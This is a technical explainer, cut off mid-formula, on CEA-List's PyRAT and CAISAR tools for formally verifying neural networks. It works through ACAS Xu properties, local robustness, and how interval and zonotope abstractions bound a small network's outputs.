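# PyRAT and CAISAR, the CEA-List tools for formally verifying neural networks

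## What PyRAT and CAISAR are and the problem they address

PyRAT and CAISAR are tools for formally verifying neural networks, developed by CEA-List, the software and systems institute of France's atomic energy commission (CEA). Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. PyRAT is a verifier that takes a network and a requirement and tries to prove that the requirement always holds. CAISAR lets users write requirements in a high-level language, sometimes about several models at once, and translates them into queries for PyRAT or another verifier.

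### Origins, licences and funding

CEA-List (2026) says that all its work aims to support industrial companies. Part of that work concerns critical software, the programs that run railways or nuclear plants, where a malfunction can injure people. Engineers have applied formal verification to such software for decades, and two platforms from that field shaped the later tools. Frama-C, which CEA-List helped to build, analyses C programs. Why3 is a platform for deductive verification. It turns a program and its specification into logical statements that together imply the program's correctness, and passes them to automatic provers. In *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*, Chihani cites both as successful common platforms for many analysis tools.

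These methods are poorly suited to neural networks. CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks* describes networks as series of very large algebraic calculations with no obvious link to the result. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) report in *CAISAR* that when CEA-List researchers tried EVA, an analysis plug-in of Frama-C, it scaled poorly even on simple questions about a network's outputs, and that a naive Python program specialised in networks quickly did better.

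CEA has been developing PyRAT (Python Reachability Assessment Tool) since 2019, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025). It is closed source, with a free academic licence for research and teaching. Girard-Satabin and colleagues presented CAISAR (Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Safety and Robustness) at a workshop in Vienna in July 2022. CAISAR is open source, under the LGPLv2 licence according to CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software*. Augustin Lemesle, a main contributor to PyRAT, also co-wrote the 2022 paper on CAISAR.

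Public programmes fund both tools. France 2030, the French government's investment plan, funds the research project SAIF, which supports CAISAR. It also funds DeepGreen, a CEA-led programme on embedded neural networks that supports both tools. CEA-List developed CAISAR within Confiance.ai, a French programme on trusted AI, and applied PyRAT to industrial cases in the same programme. PyRAT has also received funding from European research projects and the European Defence Fund.

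### Why testing leaves the question open

A neural network is a function N that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. It does so in layers. Each layer first applies a linear map, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. It then applies an activation function to each result. A network with two such layers computes

N(x) = σ₂(l₂(σ₁(l₁(x)))),

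where l₁ and l₂ are the linear maps and σ₁ and σ₂ the activation functions. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without activation functions the whole network would collapse into a single linear map, and verifying it would be easy.

Developers usually check a network by running it on sample inputs. A failed run proves that the network has an error, but successful runs show only that it behaves correctly on the inputs tested. For a network with five inputs, testing every combination of a hundred values per input takes ten billion runs and still leaves gaps between the tested points. These gaps matter because very small changes in input sometimes make a network respond wrongly. Attacks, in which a program searches for inputs that make the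 network fail, are better targeted than random tests. However, Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that neither testing nor attacks can guarantee the absence of errors.

A verifier therefore works with sets. Let X be a set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs, and write N(X) for the set of all outputs that the network produces on inputs from X. A property is the claim that

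N(X) ⊆ Y,

in words, that every input in X leads to an output in Y. A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. The claim has no bearing on inputs outside X, and someone has to choose both sets. It would be convenient to choose "all inputs" and "the correct answer", but as Lemesle and colleagues observe, nobody can write down the correct answer for every input: people train a network precisely because they lack such a rule. What remains is to find narrower claims that are worth proving, and verification work has mostly settled on two kinds, functional properties and local robustness.

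### Functional properties and ACAS Xu

A functional property states how a network should behave in a situation that its users can describe, typically in physical quantities. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing the table with neural networks that need less than three megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used an early prototype of these networks as the test case in *Reluplex*, and verification researchers have used it as a benchmark ever since.

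The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruding aircraft, two angles that describe the intruder's position and heading, the speed v_own of the system's own aircraft, and the speed v_int of the intruder. It returns a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the advisory with the lowest score is the best action.

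An earlier certification method for the collision-avoidance system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in networks with continuous inputs, and formulated ten properties to prove instead. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet, v_own ≥ 1,145 feet per second and v_int ≤ 60 feet per second, then the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500.

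The distance is about 17 kilometres and the speeds are about 349 and 18 metres per second. The property does not restrict the angles, so it has to hold for an intruder in any direction, on any heading. It only caps the score of "clear of conflict" and does not require it to be the best advisory.

The table lists all ten, with the results that Katz and colleagues obtained from Reluplex, their own verifier.

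| Property | Claim | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: clear of conflict is not the best advisory | 42 | Proved |
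| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the own aircraft: clear of conflict is not the best advisory | 42 | Proved |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right is best | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict is best | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: a strong turn is never best | 1 | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left is best | 1 | Counterexample |
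| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left is best | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away, in a different region from property 6: clear of conflict is best | 1 | Proved |

Two properties had counterexamples. The one for property 8 exposed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the remedy was to retrain the network. For property 2, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the property had been too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after an earlier turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. A verifier can determine whether N(X) ⊆ Y, but engineers must decide whether Y is the right set to require.

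### Local robustness

ACAS Xu is a favourable case because each input has a physical meaning and the network can be compared with a lookup table. Image recognition has neither advantage, so to state that a network recognises every pedestrian, one would need to describe, in pixel values, the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Lemesle and colleagues call the definition of a pedestrian in an image an open question.

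Researchers therefore fall back on a claim about the surroundings of one image. Take an input x₀ and a bound ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, argmaxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ N(x₀)ᵢ.

The left-hand condition allows every pixel value to change by up to ε, independently of the others. Argmax picks the class with the highest score, which is the network's answer, so the formula means that no change within the bound alters the answer. This too has the form N(X) ⊆ Y, where X is the set of permitted variations of x₀ and Y is the set of score lists in which the same class comes first. The concern dates back to at least 2014, when, according to CEA-List, researchers showed that disturbances invisible to the naked eye can change an AI system's output.

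Local robustness does not guarantee that the network's answer is correct. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post can still be robust at that image. A proof for one image does not carry over to others, so users check many images and report the share that pass. The choice of bound can affect both the result and the time needed to prove it. Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network at five points with five bounds. At one point, they proved robustness for a bound of 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05. At another, the network was robust for all five bounds, but the proof took six seconds for a bound of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

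### Why exact answers are expensive

Sälzer and Lange study whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies other linear constraints. When the output constraints describe a violation, such an input is a counterexample. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, which means that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in all cases.

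Their argument rebuilds a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, inside a network. In 3-SAT one looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its three parts to be true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU suffices to compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which equals 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up these values for n clauses can reach n only if some assignment satisfies them all, so whoever could always decide what such a network can output could also solve 3-SAT. Real inputs need not be exactly 0 or 1, and the original proof has flaws on this point and on the number of digits that a solution may need. Sälzer and Lange repaired both, and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Lemesle and colleagues give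 the result in the shorter form that computing N(X) exactly is NP-complete, though strictly the theorem is about the yes-or-no question.

ReLU units make neural networks hard to verify. Once the sign of each unit's input is fixed, the network is linear and linear programming can solve the verification problem in polynomial time. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to avoid checking them one by one.

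One approach uses SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a mixture of logical and arithmetic constraints. General-purpose solvers do poorly on neural networks. Katz and colleagues gave four of them eight simple questions about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two solved none, and the other two solved two each. Their own solver, Reluplex, solved all eight. It treats ReLU as a separate type of constraint and delays deciding whether a unit's input is positive or negative for as long as it can. Once it had decided this for about a tenth of the units, the constraints often determined the rest.

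Mixed-integer programming encodes the same choice for an optimisation solver. The encoding writes the input of a ReLU unit as y − s, with y and s both at least zero, and adds a variable z that is either 0 or 1. Two further inequalities force s to be zero when z = 0 and y to be zero when z = 1. In both cases y is the unit's correct output, and the solver searches over the values of z. Like SMT solving, this method aims for an exact answer and can be very slow.

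PyRAT relies on abstract interpretation. It computes a set with a simple shape that contains N(X), the set of outputs the network N can produce from inputs in X, but may be larger. It works layer by layer, replacing each operation on numbers with an operation on shapes that never loses a possible value. If the final shape lies inside Y, the set of allowed outputs, then so does N(X), and the property holds. The family of shapes is called the abstract domain. The simplest domain records a separate interval for each value. PyRAT's more precise domains include zonotopes, which also track how values depend on each other.

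Suppose a toy network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x, for inputs x in [−1, 1]. Its true outputs fill [0, 1]. An analysis with intervals bounds each term by [0, 1], and therefore their sum by [0, 2]. This proves that the output never exceeds 3. The analysis cannot prove the true claim that the output never exceeds 1, because the intervals do not record that the two terms are never positive together. It also cannot refute the false claim that the output never exceeds 0.5, so both claims remain undecided.

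A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, which PyRAT's developers call "correct". It is complete if, given enough time, it will always reach a true or false answer. Abstract interpretation is sound because the computed shape always contains the real outputs, but a single pass is incomplete, as the toy network shows. Analysing [−1, 0] and [0, 1] separately makes that network's intervals exact and proves the bound of 1. PyRAT automates such splitting, and for ReLU networks one form of it makes the method complete in principle.

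### File formats and the division of labour

A verifier needs a network and a property as input, and verifiers from different laboratories can run on the same problem only if they read the same files. The common format for networks is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which the main training frameworks support. An ONNX file describes a graph whose nodes are operators, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, and whose edges show how arrays of numbers pass from one operator to the next. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) reports that ONNX defines 193 operators, and verifiers typically handle only some of them.

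VNN-LIB plays the same role for properties. A VNN-LIB file lists constraints on a network's numbered inputs and outputs, in a notation borrowed from SMT solvers. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, uses it for its benchmarks. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*, on 14 December 2025. In the announcement, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, he offers ready-made parsers and hopes the new version will make verifiers more expressive and higher-level tools easier to build.

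CAISAR works at that higher level. PyRAT reads ONNX and VNN-LIB files directly, and anyone with a simple property can run it alone. Problems arise when the property engineers have in mind differs from the one the file can hold. This happens even with property 1 of ACAS Xu. Engineers think in feet and feet per second, while the networks compute with rescaled numbers. With the constants that Alberti and colleagues use, the threshold of 1,500 becomes about 3.991. Someone who writes the VNN-LIB file by hand has to do this conversion outside the file, where no verifier can check it.

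In CAISAR, the user writes property 1 in its original units, together with the rescaling, in WhyML, the specification language of Why3. CAISAR then produces a network and a query in formats that verifiers accept, runs the verifier the user has chosen and collects the answer. It can call nine tools this way, including PyRAT and two verifiers from outside CEA-List, α,β-CROWN and Marabou. The verifier does the proof, but on the translated query, so PyRAT's answer applies to the property the user wrote only if PyRAT is sound and CAISAR's translation preserves the property's meaning.

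## How PyRAT bounds a network's outputs

PyRAT reads a network and a property, simplifies the network, carries the whole input set through it layer by layer, and compares the resulting output bounds with the property. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how this goes. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which each range over [−1, 1], and it computes

r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), r₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = r₁ + r₂.

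The property to prove, y ≤ 2.75, is true. When both ReLU units have positive inputs, y equals (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one does, y equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. When neither does, y is 0. The true range of y is therefore [0, 2]. Proving the property this way requires checking every combination of signs, which PyRAT's first pass avoids.

### Reading and simplifying the network

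PyRAT reads ONNX files, has limited support for Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch models, and converts each network into an internal graph of layers. Users can write the property in VNN-LIB, PyRAT's own text format or Python. The simplest properties consist of an interval for each input and a condition on the outputs, and the condition may contain "and", "or" and "not". For the example, a user would give the interval [−1, 1] for each of the two inputs and the condition y0 <= 2.75, where y0 is the first output because PyRAT numbers outputs from zero. According to Lemesle and colleagues, a condition can also mix inputs and outputs, but only in limited ways.

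PyRAT then simplifies the network without changing whether the property holds. It merges a matrix multiplication with the addition that follows it, removes redundant transpositions, and drops softmax layers that do not affect the property. Softmax, often the last layer of a classifier, turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It preserves their order, so removing it does not change which class comes first. PyRAT would still need the layer to check that a class gets a probability of at least 0.9.

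Other tools make the same kind of simplification. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a framework that prepares networks and properties for 13 verifiers. One of its steps removes batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts values, by adjusting the weights of the convolution before it. This is possible because both operations are linear maps plus a constant, so they can be combined into one. Such preparation can determine whether a verifier runs at all. Of the 223 pairs of verifier and benchmark that Shriver and colleagues considered feasible, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 with it, though part of that gain came from translating file formats.

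### Intervals

PyRAT's cheapest abstract domain is the interval domain, or box domain. Its rules of arithmetic are short:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] and −[a, b] = [−b, −a].

Multiplying an interval by a positive constant scales both ends, and multiplying by a negative one also swaps them. For a layer with weight matrix W, PyRAT therefore separates the positive weights W⁺ from the negative weights W⁻. If l and u are the vectors of lower and upper bounds on the layer's inputs, its outputs lie between W⁺l + W⁻u and W⁺u + W⁻l, plus the layer's constants. An increasing function is even easier to bound because its extremes lie at the ends of the interval, so ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. Bounding a network this way takes about twice as much computation as running it once.

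Boxes don't record how values depend on each other, as in the absolute-value network earlier. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic computes x − x as [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2], although the result is always 0. Such cases are common in networks because each value feeds many units in the next layer, and later layers combine the results.

A teaching example by PyRAT's lead developer shows how fast the error grows. Lemesle (2023), in *Validation et certification (5/6)*, takes two inputs in [0, 1] and a network with no activation functions:

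x₃ = 2x₁ + x₂, x₄ = −x₁ + x₂,
x₅ = −0.5x₃ + 2x₄, x₆ = −x₃ + x₄,
y = x₅ − x₆.

Interval arithmetic bounds y by [−4.5, 6]. Substituting each line into the next gives x₅ = −3x₁ + 1.5x₂ and x₆ = −3x₁, so y = 1.5x₂ and its true range is [0, 1.5]. After three layers, the computed interval is seven times as wide as the true range.

In the two-input example, intervals give the exact range [−2, 2] for both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the exact range [0, 2] for both r₁ and r₂. The error comes in the last step, where adding the last two ranges gives [0, 4]. In fact r₁ and r₂ can't both be 2 at once, because r₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and r₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1, but the intervals don't record how they depend on x₂. The upper bound of 4 is too weak to prove y ≤ 2.75.

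### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps the missing information by writing every value in terms of shared variables. These variables, the noise symbols ε₁, …, ε_m, range independently over [−1, 1]. Each value xᵢ in a layer has the form

xᵢ = βᵢ + αᵢ₁ε₁ + αᵢ₂ε₂ + … + αᵢ_mε_m,

where the number βᵢ is the centre and the coefficients αᵢⱼ are the generators. The zonotope is the set of all points that appear as the noise symbols take every possible combination of values. In a two-dimensional example from Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, the pair (2 + ε₁, 3 + ε₁ + ε₂) describes a parallelogram. Its centre is the point (2, 3). The symbol ε₁ moves both coordinates together and stretches the point into a diagonal line, and ε₂ then stretches that line vertically.

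An input interval [l, u] becomes (u + l)/2 + ((u − l)/2)ε, with a separate noise symbol ε for each input. This conversion is exact because a box is itself a zonotope. The permitted variations of an image in a local robustness property also form a box, so a zonotope represents them exactly too.

Reading off the bounds of a value is easy. The value is largest when every noise symbol with a positive coefficient equals 1 and every one with a negative coefficient equals −1, and it is smallest in the opposite case. Hence

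βᵢ − Σⱼ|αᵢⱼ| ≤ xᵢ ≤ βᵢ + Σⱼ|αᵢⱼ|,

and both bounds are attained. In Albarghouthi's parallelogram, the second coordinate lies between 1 and 5.

Linear layers cause no loss at all. Collect the centres in a vector β and the generators in a matrix α, so that the layer's input is x = αε + β. A layer with weights W and constants c then outputs

Wx + c = (Wα)ε + (Wβ + c).

This is again a zonotope in the same noise symbols. Each choice of ε gives exactly the output that the layer would compute from the corresponding input, so the new zonotope contains all the possible outputs and no others. In Lemesle's linear network, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂. The ε₁ terms cancel during the computation, leaving y = 0.75 + 0.75ε₂, whose range [0, 1.5] is the network's true output range.

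In the two-input example, the inputs are x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. After the first linear layer, the zonotope represents the two outputs as ε₁ + ε₂ and ε₁ − ε₂. Their bounds are no tighter than those of the boxes, but the opposite signs of ε₂ show that the two values cannot both reach 2.

### The ReLU abstraction

Suppose the input to a ReLU unit has bounds l and u. If l ≥ 0, the unit leaves its input's expression unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. Both results are exact. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable. Its graph bends inside the interval, so no linear expression in the noise symbols can represent its output exactly.

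PyRAT encloses the bent graph between two parallel lines. The upper line joins the graph's endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is a = u/(u − l), and since it passes through (l, 0), its equation is ax − al, or

ax + b, with b = −ul/(u − l).

The number b is positive because l is negative. ReLU curves upwards, so its graph never rises above the line between its endpoints. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. It stays below the graph, because a lies between 0 and 1: for positive x, ax is at most x, and for negative x, ax is below 0. For every x in [l, u], therefore,

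ax ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ ax + b.

The line midway between the two is ax + b/2, and the true output is never more than b/2 away from it. A new noise symbol ε_new stands for that distance:

y = ax + b/2 + (b/2)ε_new.

Since x is an expression in the old noise symbols, y is an expression in those symbols and the new one. The term ax keeps the link between the unit's output and the network's inputs, and only the error term has no link to anything else.

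PyRAT took this formula from DeepZ, a verifier developed at ETH Zurich. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues proved that the slope a = u/(u − l) gives the parallelogram with the smallest area. For a slope λ below a, the area is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For λ above a, it is λ(−l)(u − l), which grows with λ. The two expressions are equal at λ = a, so the area is smallest there. For an input in [−2, 2], the parallelogram has area 4, half the area of the rectangle used with intervals.

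Minimising the area for each unit does not guarantee the best bounds at the end of the network. Singh and colleagues note that one could instead minimise the volume of the whole output zonotope, but that this would take too much computation. Albarghouthi calls designing such abstractions an art, because it is hard to predict which ones will work well in practice. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still adds one noise symbol per unstable ReLU and treats stable units exactly.

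Both units in the example are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2. That gives a = 0.5 and b = 1, and so

r₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃,
r₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄.

In the sum, ε₂ cancels:

y = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄.

The coefficients of the noise symbols add up to 2, so y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound has improved from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.75. The lower bound has become worse because the lower edge of each parallelogram dips below zero, so the zonotope includes negative values that a sum of two ReLU outputs cannot take.

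### Sigmoid and conversion to integers

The same idea works for curved functions. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. PyRAT again uses the slope of the line between the endpoints,

a = (σ(u) − σ(l))/(u − l),

and then needs to know how far the curve strays from a line of that slope. Let g(x) = σ(x) − ax, and let g_min and g_max be its smallest and largest values on [l, u]. Then

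y = ax + c + δε_new, with c = (g_max + g_min)/2 and δ = (g_max − g_min)/2.

This is sound because σ(x) − ax always lies between c − δ and c + δ. The extreme values of g occur either at the ends of the interval or where the curve has slope a. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), so those points satisfy σ(x) = (1 ± √(1 − 4a))/2, and a verifier can compute them directly. (The formula that Lemesle and colleagues print has only half the necessary error term, which looks like a misprint.)

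On [−2, 2], PyRAT's result is roughly y = 0.190x + 0.5 + 0.041ε_new. DeepZ uses a flatter line, whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. This gives y = 0.105x + 0.5 + 0.171ε_new, with an error term about four times as large. However, DeepZ's expression has exactly the sigmoid's output range, [0.119, 0.881], while PyRAT's has a wider range, [0.078, 0.922]. This matters little because PyRAT can take the exact range from the box domain. Girard-Satabin and colleagues reported in 2022 that PyRAT outperformed the similar domains of ERAN, the toolkit that contains DeepZ's method, on the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. The hyperbolic tangent is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, so the same derivation covers it.

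Sigmoid units add more noise symbols than ReLU units because a sigmoid is curved everywhere and needs a new symbol whenever its input can vary. A ReLU is often stable, in which case it needs no new symbol.

Some networks also convert decimal numbers to integers, especially those that engineers have compressed for small devices. The graph of such a conversion is a staircase. If l and u lie on the same step, the output is a constant and the abstraction is exact. Otherwise PyRAT uses a line of slope 1 and a noise symbol for the rounding:

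- rounding to the nearest integer changes x by at most 0.5 either way, so y = x + 0.5ε_new;
- rounding down lowers x by less than 1, so y = x − 0.5 + 0.5ε_new;
- rounding up raises x by less than 1, so y = x + 0.5 + 0.5ε_new.

Cutting off the decimals rounds positive numbers down and negative ones up, so an interval that contains both needs the wider form y = x + ε_new. The right formula therefore depends on how the network's software converts decimal numbers to integers. The ONNX file format's specification of the *Cast* operator gives no rounding rule for this conversion, and leaves the result undefined when the number is outside the integer type's range. Lemesle and colleagues are also unclear about the rounding rule, since they print the formula for rounding to the nearest integer next to a centre that fits rounding up. A verifier that assumed the wrong rule could prove a property that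 does not hold for the network as it is actually run.

PyRAT has since added support for more functions than these. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and floor among the functions it supports, and recurrent networks and transformers among the architectures.

### Rewriting the network to suit zonotopes

Many properties compare two outputs. If PyRAT computed separate bounds for each output and compared those, it would throw away the relations that the zonotope had preserved. Lemesle and colleagues give an example with the property y₀ ≤ y₁ and the outputs

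y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁.

y₀ lies in [−7, 3] and y₁ in [−3, 3]. Because these ranges overlap, they don't prove the property on their own. But the difference y₀ − y₁ = 2ε₀ − 2 lies in [−4, 0], so it is never positive, which proves the property.

PyRAT gets this effect by adding a final layer that computes such differences and restating the property in terms of the new outputs. The layer is linear, so it adds no error. For local robustness with ten classes, it would compute nine differences, each a rival class's score minus the original class's score, and all nine would have to stay negative. DNNV also adds layers to a network, but it uses two, one with ReLU units, to turn a general condition on the outputs into a standard robustness question, so that verifiers limited to such questions can handle it.

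PyRAT also rewrites max-pooling, an operation common in image networks that replaces each small window of values with the largest one. The maximum of two values is

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

If a is larger, the ReLU adds the difference to b. Otherwise it adds nothing. Larger windows need several rounds of comparison. For four values, PyRAT compares two pairs and then compares the larger value from each pair. The rewritten network contains only linear operations and ReLU units, for which the zonotope domain already has an abstraction. When one value is always the larger, the ReLU is stable and the result is exact.

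DNNV can do a similar conversion, which DNNV's *DNN Simplification* lists as optional, but according to Lemesle and colleagues it relies on a longer formula:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

The last two terms together equal b, so the formulas agree in exact arithmetic. But a zonotope approximates the three ReLU units separately, and when b can have either sign, the last two units add their own errors. If a and b range independently over [−1, 1], the true maximum also lies in [−1, 1]. PyRAT's formula gives 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃, which has the range [−1, 2]. The longer formula adds two error terms of size 0.25, which widens the range to [−1.5, 2.5]. PyRAT's version also makes the convolutions that extract the values a third smaller, because it needs only a − b and b.

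*CAPM* (2024) also uses the shorter identity, going through a window one value at a time and updating the largest value so far. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) avoids the extra error in another way. It subtracts a known lower bound from b before the second ReLU, so that this ReLU is always stable, and adds the bound back afterwards.

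Rewriting can loosen the bounds in some domains, such as intervals. Interval arithmetic would give the exact range [−1, 1] for max(a, b), but it gives [−1, 3] for ReLU(a − b) + b because b appears twice.

### Limiting the number of noise symbols

Each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol, which adds a column to the generator matrix. A layer with d values and m noise symbols has a d × m matrix, and the work for each operation on the layer grows at least in proportion to the matrix's size. An analysis of all small changes to a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels starts with 150,528 symbols, one for each pixel value, before any ReLU adds more.

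Results for DeepZ show how the size of the input set affects both running time and precision. Singh and colleagues trained a network with 34,688 hidden units to be easy to verify, then tested it on images of handwritten digits. With a bound of 0.1 on the change to each pixel, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties in an average of 5 seconds. With a bound of 0.2 it proved 79% in 7 seconds, and with 0.3 only 37% in 17 seconds. Singh and colleagues attribute the longer running times to the number of units that become unstable as the bound grows. A larger bound makes the abstraction looser and also makes more of the properties false, and the share of proved properties does not separate these two effects.

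PyRAT limits the computation required by merging noise symbols when their number exceeds a set maximum. A simple way to merge a group of symbols is to replace them in each value with its own new symbol, whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of the old coefficients. The new symbol covers every contribution that the old ones could make together, so the result stays sound, but merging loses the link between values that shared the old symbols.

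In the two-input example, merging ε₂, ε₃ and ε₄ after the ReLU layer would give

r₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + ε₅ and r₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + ε₆.

The individual ranges of r₁ and r₂ do not change, but ε₂ can no longer cancel in the sum, so the range of y grows from [−1, 3] to [−2, 4]. The bounds therefore depend on which symbols are merged. PyRAT has several heuristics for choosing them, and users can adjust the settings to suit the network. Merging saves the most when a layer has far more symbols than values. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) merges error terms in a related kind of zonotope, reducing their number to the number of dimensions.

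### Combining domains and checking the property

PyRAT can run several domains in the same analysis, and by default it includes boxes, which add little computation. Boxes bound the output of a single ReLU exactly but lose the relations between variables in linear layers, while zonotopes handle linear layers exactly but lose precision at unstable ReLUs. Both sets of bounds are sound, so the true value lies in their intersection. The table gives the ranges for the example.

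| Value | True range | Boxes | Zonotope | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| r₁ and r₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] |

The lower bound on y comes from the boxes and the upper bound from the zonotope. In a deeper network, combining them would also help later layers. If y were the input of another ReLU, that unit would be unstable under the zonotope alone, because the zonotope's lower bound on y is −1. The boxes' lower bound of 0 makes the unit stable, so the zonotope passes through it without adding a noise symbol or losing precision.

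After computing the bounds, PyRAT compares them with the property. If every output within the bounds satisfies the property, the verdict is "True". If every output within them violates it, as with the claim y ≥ 4, the verdict is "False", and PyRAT returns a point from the input box as a counterexample. PyRAT also looks for counterexamples before the analysis by running the original network on random inputs and on inputs from adversarial attacks, and stops if it finds one.

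The property y ≤ 2.75 is true, so that search must fail. The range [0, 3] is also inconclusive, because it contains values on both sides of 2.75. A single pass with boxes and zonotopes therefore returns "Unknown". To prove the property, PyRAT must either use a tighter shape, such as a zonotope with added constraints, or split the problem into smaller ones.

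## How PyRAT refines an undecided analysis

### Constrained zonotopes

A constrained zonotope cuts off the part of the parallelogram that lies below the graph of an unstable ReLU. It keeps the linear expressions of the plain zonotope and adds linear inequalities that the noise symbols have to satisfy:

xᵢ = βᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼεⱼ, where every εⱼ lies in [−1, 1] and Σⱼ Aₖⱼεⱼ + bₖ ≥ 0 for k = 1, …, K.

All the values in a layer share the same K inequalities. PyRAT starts with none and adds two at each unstable ReLU with input x and output y: y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, which hold for every ReLU. These inequalities reduce the parallelogram to a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has half the area and is the smallest convex shape that contains the whole graph.

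The price is that bounds become harder to read off, because setting every noise symbol to its own extreme may now violate an inequality. A linear programming solver could find the true minimum. Lemesle and colleagues decided against one because such solvers slow down as constraints accumulate, and because their rounding errors can make a bound wrong. PyRAT uses Lagrange multipliers instead. It gives each inequality a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 and subtracts λₖ times its left-hand side from the value to be minimised. That left-hand side is never negative for permitted noise symbols, so the subtraction can only lower the result. The inequalities can then be dropped, and the minimum is again easy to read:

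min xᵢ ≥ βᵢ − Σₖ λₖbₖ − Σⱼ |αᵢⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ|.

This lower bound holds for any non-negative multipliers, and the best ones give the exact minimum over the constrained zonotope. PyRAT searches for the best ones by gradient ascent, improving the multipliers in small steps. The bound is valid whenever the search stops. For an upper bound, PyRAT applies the same method to −xᵢ.

In the two-input example, the plain zonotope gave y = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, with a lower bound of −1. Two of the four new inequalities are

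r₁ ≥ 0, that is, 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ ≥ 0, and
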